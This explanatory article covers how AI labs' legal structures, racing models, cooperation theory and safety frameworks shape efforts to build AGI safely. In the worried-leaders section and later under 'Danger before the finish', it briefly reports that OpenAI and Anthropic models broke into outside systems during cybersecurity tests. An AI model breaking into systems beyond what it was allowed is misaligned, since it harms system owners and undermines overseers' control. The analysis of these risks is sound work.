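# How AI labs organise themselves to develop artificial general intelligence safely

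## The labs, their legal forms and the choices they face

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. A small number of companies, known as labs, are trying to build it, and most say they want to do so safely. They are organised in different ways. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, a trust shares control of Anthropic with the company's shareholders, and Google DeepMind belongs to one of the largest companies in the world. A few other organisations hope to influence the technology without building the most powerful systems.

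The labs do not share a definition of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". Others aim past AGI at superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best people in nearly every field. These differences matter whenever a company promises to do something once AGI arrives, because the same system could count as AGI at one lab but not at another.

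A model is the program at the core of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, which a lab adjusts by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, a process called training. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far, and a frontier lab is an organisation that trains frontier models. Because that level keeps rising, a lab that stops training new models soon falls behind.

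### Why the labs' own leaders are worried

Several leaders of these companies have said for years that the technology could be catastrophic. Around the time of OpenAI's founding, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", a remark the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. They reason that a model's behaviour comes from training, not from code written line by line, and that nobody can yet check reliably what a model will do in circumstances it has not met before. If such a system became better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, and pursued something its makers never intended, they might be unable to correct it. An obedient system would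 also be dangerous, because it would give a great advantage to whoever commanded it, including criminals and governments. Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, an account of the labs' lobbying in July 2026, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both already disclosed cases in which their advanced models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible", according to Astral Codex Ten. In July 2026, according to Axios, he described the danger as a future in which a handful of companies and governments control AI.

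### How the labs came about

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few companies took general AI seriously. Legg had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Hassabis has said that as such systems come close, it might be best to pause and analyse them in minute detail. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the founders hoped to gather the field's talent in one place under careful leadership, so that nobody would have to hurry.

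Google became the leader to worry about when it bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email later came out in litigation. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December. Astral Codex Ten argues that founding OpenAI probably started a race, so the lab could hardly claim to be preventing one.

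Some of OpenAI's staff also came to worry about the company, and a group that included the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left and founded Anthropic in 2021, presenting it as the more safety-conscious alternative. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, set up xAI in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a company with one goal, one product and one roadmap that would not compete to release models frequently. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that works on AI designed to make trustworthy predictions instead of acting in the world. All of these organisations were attempts to do better than OpenAI, and all except LawZero also became its competitors.

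The table gives the position in late 2026. Where a lab is part of a larger company, the board in question is the parent's.

| Organisation | Founded | Legal form | Who chooses the board | Trains frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Nonprofit in control of a public benefit corporation | The nonprofit, OpenAI Foundation | Yes |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Delaware public benefit corporation, on the stock market since November 2026 | A trust elects most directors, shareholders the rest | Yes |
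| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's shareholders; its two founders have about half the votes | Yes |
| Meta | 2004, as Facebook | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has most of the votes | Yes |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2023 | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary Texas corporation | SpaceX's shareholders; Musk has most of the votes | Yes |
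| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Private company | Not public | No release as of late August 2026 |
| LawZero | 2025 | Nonprofit | No shareholders; the nonprofit chooses its own | No |

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The lab took the name SpaceXAI five months later, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) puts Musk's share of the votes at 84% and describes talks on a merger with Tesla, so the lab's row in the table may soon change again. At Anthropic the trust picks four of seven directors, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported shortly before the company went public. The row for Safe Superintelligence is the least certain. Globes'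 *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put its fundraising at $7 billion and suggested that a first product might be close.

### What the legal forms require

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors choose and oversee the chief executive. Directors owe the corporation duties of care and loyalty. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, the ultimate purpose of their decisions is to advance shareholder value, as Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). Judges rarely second-guess everyday business decisions, so a board can still spend heavily on safety if it believes the spending will pay off in the long run.

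Directors have less discretion when they sell control of the company. Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 Delaware case, they must then seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, and courts examine more closely how they did so. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. The offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, according to Gadinis, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum.

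A charitable nonprofit has no shareholders. It holds its assets for a stated purpose, and nobody may take the surplus as profit. No owner has a financial reason to sue when directors neglect that purpose, and members of the public usually have no standing to sue. American law makes the state attorney general responsible for enforcing the purpose. The attorney general can investigate a charity, take its directors to court and object when charitable assets pass into private hands. A nonprofit may also own a business. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and reorganised it in October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The reorganisation left the nonprofit with 26% of the company's shares and special rights to appoint all its directors and replace them at any time.

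The public benefit corporation (PBC) sits between these two. It can pay dividends to shareholders, but its certificate of incorporation must also name a public benefit. Anthropic's certificate commits the company to building and looking after advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Delaware has allowed the form since 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024), the board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the certificate. The statute does not rank or weight the three.

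Only shareholders can go to court over that balance, and only if they hold enough stock. The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires 2% of the outstanding shares, which several plaintiffs may hold together. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. OpenAI has not yet gone public, so a lawsuit there requires the full 2%. That is worth some $10 billion, given that OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% at about $130 billion in October 2025, so only a very large investor or a coalition could sue. At Anthropic, shares worth $2 million have been enough since November 2026. A member of the public who thinks that a lab is endangering everyone has no such right at either company, although directors are legally required to take that person's interests into account.

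Delaware's Court of Chancery decided its first case on these duties in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*. A private PBC had raised money from two existing investors on terms that would lift their holding from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal, complaining mainly that it had not tested the market properly. The judge held that the Revlon duty to seek the best price does not bind the directors of a PBC, though courts might still scrutinise a sale more closely. The judge then dismissed the claims under a statutory safe harbour, which protects a director's informed and disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The plaintiffs had argued only about money and had not challenged the board's balancing of interests as a whole.

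Simmerman and colleagues, who advise companies on such matters at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, conclude that PBC boards which meet these conditions should have significant protection and flexibility. Directors who turn down a lucrative takeover because they distrust the buyer are much better protected than Twitter's would have been. Directors who release a risky model after weighing the risks in writing and finding the benefits larger are very probably better protected too. PBC status allows a board to put safety ahead of profit but does little to require this, so a great deal depends on who the directors are.

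PBC status does not change who elects the board. Shareholders do, as at any other company, unless the company arranges otherwise, as OpenAI has with its Foundation and Anthropic with its trust. A company can also give up PBC status. Musk created xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, and it later dropped the designation, according to the CNBC report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI No Longer a Public Benefit Corporation*.

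### Three decisions, and how to judge them

A lab's founders therefore have to decide who controls it. They can give investors the final say, keep it for themselves, or give it to people with no financial stake. They also have to consider whether that choice will hold once very large sums of money depend on it.

Labs must also decide whether to build at the frontier. A lab that trains frontier models can study the most capable systems directly and has some standing with competitors and officials. It also needs billions of dollars, and its work may lead to dangerous capabilities sooner. LawZero has stayed out of frontier development. Safe Superintelligence set out to build at the frontier but, for at least its first two years, chose not to compete in selling the products that usually fund such work.

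The state can regulate a lab, buy from it or stop it, and the labs' leaders want different policies. Axios reports that in July 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. Altman wanted the government, rather than any one company, to control the tools for slowing AI development, while Zuckerberg argued for spreading access widely.

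Each decision rests on a theory of change, an organisation's account of how its actions lead to the outcome it wants. For example, a guest at a party might stay sober and offer to drive some friends home. The theory of change is that a sober driver makes fewer mistakes, so the friends arrive safely. Even if that theory is sound, the good the offer does depends on its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens and what would have happened without it. The effect is large if a drunk friend would otherwise have driven, and close to zero if another sober guest could have. If everyone would otherwise have taken the train, the offer would needlessly expose them to the risk of driving at night.

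Disputes about AI labs often depend on how much sooner a careful lab would reach superintelligence than a less careful one. Astral Codex Ten asks readers to choose between OpenAI reaching it in 2040 and Meta (which the blog calls Facebook) reaching it in 2044. With those dates OpenAI looks like the better choice, because four years is a short delay and OpenAI would be more likely to use whatever safety methods existed. But the blog says it made up the dates, and that the real ones might be 2030 and 2060. In that case, thirty more years of research could matter far more than which company got there first.

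## Why competition can push labs to cut safety

A lab with close rivals may take fewer precautions than it would alone, because testing a system takes time and staff that the lab could use to get ahead. Comparing a careful lab that finishes in 2040 with a less careful one that finishes in 2044 leaves this out, because it treats each lab's caution as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of the problem. Much of the later theory of AI races builds on that model.

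### The racing model

In a simple model of the race, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is its score if it takes no precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

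A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage D. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can win only by making up the gap with fewer precautions, so its own safety must be below s − D, and its expected payoff from winning is below s − D too. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower expects s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only if

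s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of up to D/e, or full safety if D/e is 1 or more, without tempting the follower to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader can choose safety of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, and the risk of disaster is 0.8. With e = 0.5, it can choose up to 0.4, and the risk is 0.6. In the second case, a follower that lets the leader win expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. To overtake, it would have to drop its own safety just below 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, which would give it slightly less than 0.2. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would expect 0.3 from letting it win and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. The leader wins at both levels of enmity, but it gives up most of its precautions to avoid being overtaken.

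Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and average the risk over all the draws. A large μ means that ability does far more than corner-cutting to decide who wins. They also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that do not know even that. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Whose capability teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
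|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, whatever the teams know. More teams also make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. Extra teams then reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

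The authors were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Whether it is worse to know everyone's capability or only one's own depends on the other parameters. In the table, knowing everyone's is safer at e = 0.5, but if μ rises to 5, the risk with two teams is 10% when they know each other's capability and 3% when each knows only its own.

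This result depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so that a team that is behind can still win. Rivals compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. On balance, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except when a small lead is almost enough to guarantee winning. The paper's historical example is the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing to help build it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

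There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development, while those who had fallen behind took more risks. The finding comes from exploratory analyses, and people may behave differently in a game than they would when running a company.

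### When rivals can cooperate

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to be more careful than the race would otherwise allow. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all three then at OpenAI, worked out when a company would keep to such an understanding. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of safety and defects if it does not. Let p be the probability it gives to its rival cooperating. Its payoff is a if both cooperate, b if only it does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. Cooperating is rational when

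pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

If a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1, the left side is 3p and the right side is 3p + 1, so the company defects however much it trusts its rival. If fines or lawsuits bring c down to 2, the condition becomes 3p > p + 1, so the company cooperates when it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

Companies cooperate more easily when they trust each other more, gain more from being careful together, and lose less by being the only careful one. It also helps if cheating brings a smaller advantage, or if a race in which everyone cheats would be worse for all of them. Close competitors have more to gain from cheating, and OpenAI's pledge to assist a rival close to AGI was meant to relieve that pressure. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues concede that real companies may not agree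 on what counts as cheating, or may underinvest in safety without meaning to.

Demis Hassabis was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote the exchange and ask why such an agreement is so hard to reach. They model two firms that can each stop developing for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, they race only up to a definite point. If detection is too slow, both may race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm is then tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping early works again only when detection is faster still.

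### How much the prize matters

In the 2013 model, the race has one finish line and one winner. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI development must work this way. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and from how the market and regulators responded. The race may also have no end, in which case companies compete to stay ahead and a lead is valuable only while it lasts. So far no lab has shut the others out, and five of the organisations described above are all training frontier models.

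Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which arriving early improves a lab's chance of commercial leadership but doesn't guarantee it. In the model, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

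These are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would go at that speed. The model is more useful for showing where the pressure comes from. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the running total of danger, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

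N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the value of a month's head start in the contest, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three labs, the result is about 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 from the contest. Under the common rule, the result would be 0.25%. If the prize depended half as strongly on arriving early, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.

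Gan also finds that competition would no longer push labs to cut safety if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and labs would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, open publication would relieve less of this pressure, because labs publish late and keep some research secret, and what they release also reaches foreign rivals.

More labs make the race worse here too, with the chance of catastrophe rising from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a different model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Anyone who founds a lab to be more careful than the others also adds a competitor, and has to weigh that against whatever good the lab does.

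Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. This would explain why some executives warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology, though executives who sincerely think their own lab is the safest would do the same.

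### When customers pay for safety

Under the score c − s, every precaution puts a lab at a disadvantage. In practice, some precautions also make a product better, and a lab would take those without any agreement. Askell and colleagues point out that customers pay less for products they know to be unsafe, and that courts and regulators can make failures expensive. Drug companies gain from being first to market, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and the market make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure.

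Competition can also lead firms to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads the sellers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because others keep part of the value its safety work creates. Frontier labs are in the provider's position when other businesses build on their models.

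Tsoy focuses on harms such as toxic output, misinformation and misuse. Customers can notice at least some of these and switch to a competitor. They cannot easily judge the risk of a catastrophe, and much of the damage would fall on people who are not customers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats as a typical market failure. A court also cannot make a company pay more than it has. Markets therefore probably reward everyday reliability much more than protection against rare disasters, which limits how far customers alone could drive the race to the top that Anthropic hopes for.

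Forcing labs to devote more computing power to safety also has a drawback, because they respond by racing harder. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25% of its computing power, capability research rises from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%, but the faster race cancels part of the benefit.

### Danger before the finish

In the 2013 model, nothing can go wrong until somebody wins, and only the winner's precautions affect the risk. Real systems can do damage during development, as the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's security tests showed. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's carelessness also adds to the risk. The more it adds, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side's precautions then protect everyone and each side relies more on the other to take them.

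An ongoing risk of disaster can also give rivals a reason to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the more advanced system is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race at full speed or slow down so that safety research can keep up.

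The outcome depends on the size of the hazard. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is unstable. Between these limits, either pattern can persist. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if they slowed down together, but a leader facing a rival determined to race gets a payoff of 0.340 if it slows down and 0.345 if it races. Firms also have to slow down early enough, because a leader already far ahead of safety research keeps racing.

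In this model, both firms know how large the hazard is, but the leaders of real labs disagree about it. A leader who thinks the hazard is small, as Zuckerberg appears to, would see little reason to slow down.

Firms also need to know what their rivals are doing. In the middle range, restraint breaks down if a firm can hide a new model long enough to build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with employee-like access, to reveal progress sooner. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information about rivals could be dangerous, but in their model teams choose a level of safety once and cannot react to each other afterwards. Labs that watch each other for years are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, so the case for openness is probably stronger.

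The models give different predictions about what happens when one lab slows down by itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down too if the lab's commitment to slowing down is convincing. Gan finds that the response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without it, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main scenario, a larger slowdown makes rivals slow down, but only partly, so it achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. That gives a lab a selfish reason to ask for regulation, as Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News, because common rules would let it be careful without falling behind.

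## Building frontier systems in order to make them safer

In most of the racing models, an extra competitor makes disaster more likely. Anthropic's founders worried about a race but started another frontier lab anyway, because they thought a careful company could do more to make the industry safer than to speed it up. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out most of the reasoning. Amodei (2026) restated it that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, when the company was one of the leaders.

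### The argument for building

The argument assumes that powerful AI is coming whether or not a careful lab helps to build it. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more data and computing power. The same team went on to build the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI, using about 250 times as much computing power as its predecessor. In 2023 Anthropic expected a further thousandfold increase within five years, and it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. The company wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries but had to prepare for the one it expected.

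The forecast of rapid progress has held up well. But scaling laws only describe what a given amount of computing power will achieve. Companies decide how much to spend on it, and a successful new lab can change those decisions.

Anthropic's next premise is that some safety research requires frontier models. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, is one example of a safety method that works only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, Anthropic expects that convincing evidence of this will come only from working with them. The company believes that renting access to another lab's model is not enough, because researchers have to retrain a model and examine its internal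 workings.

The argument about access has weakened since 2023. Several companies now let anyone download capable models in full, so outsiders can do much of this work without founding a lab. They still cannot study the newest private systems or observe them during training.

Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. He argued that slowing down to work on aligning the weaker models of that time, meaning making them pursue what their makers intend, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, capable models are well worth studying, but a lab at the frontier in 2023 probably learned less than Anthropic had hoped. The early years may have mattered mainly because they gave the company the staff, chips and money to be at the frontier later.

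A leading lab may also influence people outside it. Amodei hopes that other companies will adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, that good practices will attract talented staff and push rivals to match them, and that detailed reports on risk will help the public oversee the industry. This is the "race to the top", which he stresses does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Governments may listen to a leading lab too. Amodei testified before US senators in July 2023. According to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, many people in AI safety found him more credible than other executives because Anthropic had once held back a chatbot.

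If all this is right, a careful lab lowers the total risk from AI, including the risk from systems that it did not build.

The research itself does not require a lab to sell anything, but training frontier models is expensive. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3, the company's newest model in early 2024, had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected frontier models trained that year to cost about $1 billion, and the trend pointed to $10 billion for the next generation. Money on this scale comes from investors and customers, who want a successful product in return. In *Anthropic*, a critical note on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objected that the company had not discussed incentives at all, although its founders, funders and employees would all have enormous reasons to go faster. Matuschak also asked why other labs would take any notice of its safety work.

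### OpenAI's argument for gradual release

OpenAI makes a separate argument for releasing systems as well as building them. Altman set it out in February 2023 in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay on the company's website. He argued that people and governments adapt better to a series of modest changes than to a single enormous one. If a lab releases each model as it becomes ready, users discover its faults while the stakes are still fairly low, and legislators have real systems to regulate. The lab also learns from mistakes it would not have found by itself.

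Altman also argued that starting early, while chips are scarcer, might make the later stages of AI development slower and easier to manage. If developers stopped improving AI while chips kept getting cheaper and more plentiful, unused computing power, known as a compute overhang, would build up. Whoever resumed the work could then make a sudden leap. Altman accepted that the balance of benefits and risks could shift as systems came closer to AGI, and that OpenAI would then have to change its plans for release.

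OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 supports the point about adaptation. Perrigo writes that it alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. But it also set off a frenzy of investment, which counts against the argument about timing. Altman's reasoning works best if the supply of chips grows at the same rate whatever the labs release, but a hugely popular product gives companies a reason to buy far more chips.

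### What rivals have copied

Safety methods do spread from lab to lab. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published an influential version in 2017, and it became a standard part of making chatbots. Anthropic acknowledges a long debate about whether this was "really" safety research, since it also makes models more valuable, but maintains that it was. However, a method that improves the product will spread without any lab setting an example, and it may also speed up the industry.

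Precautions that do not attract customers are a better test. Anthropic uses classifiers, filters that check what people ask a model and what it answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In a review of its own safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated these safeguards in May 2025 and that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers. The review does not name these companies or show that they got the idea from Anthropic. Any lab would face a scandal if its model helped someone make such a weapon, so several could have introduced classifiers independently.

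When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He names no practice or company, so the claim is hard to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise whatever they think it values, giving its rivals a false impression of what recruits care about.

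Anthropic's recruitment also takes safety-minded researchers away from rival labs, a drawback Amodei does not mention. According to Perrigo, he and six senior colleagues left OpenAI to start the company, and seven more soon followed. OpenAI lost fourteen people who might have argued for caution from the inside.

Customers could reward safety too. Jack Clark, one of the founders, told Perrigo that Anthropic's essential bet was to show "that a safer technology makes more money". By September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. But its customers may have come for reasons other than safety. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, dates the change in the two companies' fortunes to late 2025, when Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool. OpenAI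 responded by putting more resources into its own coding product. In this case a rival did follow Anthropic's lead, but to compete over a product rather than to match a safety precaution.

Public risk reports have spread less. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, with an overall judgement of the danger from its models and its reasons for going ahead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, found in early 2026 that no other frontier company explained such decisions in a structured way. Rivals may start to, but it will be hard to tell whether they are imitating Anthropic or complying with rules in California and the European Union, which already call for broadly similar information.

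Anthropic had also hoped that its tests would lead people to agree on when AI had become dangerous, but it concedes that this mostly did not happen. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

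### How safety frameworks spread

The best-documented example of a practice spreading between labs is the frontier safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Anthropic credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

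Twelve companies had safety frameworks by December 2025, according to an updated version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's. Fewer companies have adopted the more demanding parts. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to testing models in a way that does not underestimate what they can do.

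Governments were also pressing for safety policies. In September 2023 Britain's technology secretary asked leading AI companies for theirs. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, published answers on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government also recommended that companies decide in advance which dangerous capabilities would make them slow down or pause, much as Anthropic had done in its policy. OpenAI published its framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, a few days before a summit in Seoul where sixteen companies promised to produce such a framework.

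Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed safety policies before the Seoul pledge, as METR noted in August 2024. The other nine policies came later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in February 2025, the deadline set in Seoul.

Most of the labs' frameworks came after a joint promise, and several came close to its deadline. If the labs had mainly been following a respected rival, the frameworks would probably have appeared at scattered times and without any request. Their contents are better evidence of imitation than their timing. METR and Anthropic probably supplied the template, while governments provided most of the pressure to use it. Anthropic still deserves some credit, because a minister can more easily recommend a policy that a company has already adopted. But the idea came from METR, which builds no frontier models, and OpenAI or Google DeepMind might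 have tried it first if Anthropic had not existed.

Outside pressure also failed to get every company to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these frameworks, lists six companies that made the Seoul commitments but have not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

Imitation can also lower standards. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, told Perrigo in 2024 that voluntary policies like these "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". When Anthropic loosened parts of its policy in February 2026, Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken theirs. They did welcome one addition, Anthropic's promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable.

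### Holding back Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company had about fifty employees then, and Perrigo estimates that the decision cost billions of dollars. Amodei's reason was that releasing Claude might start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He repeated this in February 2026, in remarks carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, and added that an arms race might not have left enough time to build such systems safely.

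A race began anyway, and Claude may have helped to start it before its public release. OpenAI was working on similar tools and at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot. According to Daily Sabah, which cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, he told employees to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. If OpenAI would otherwise have kept to March, the rumours brought the chatbot boom forward by three or four months.

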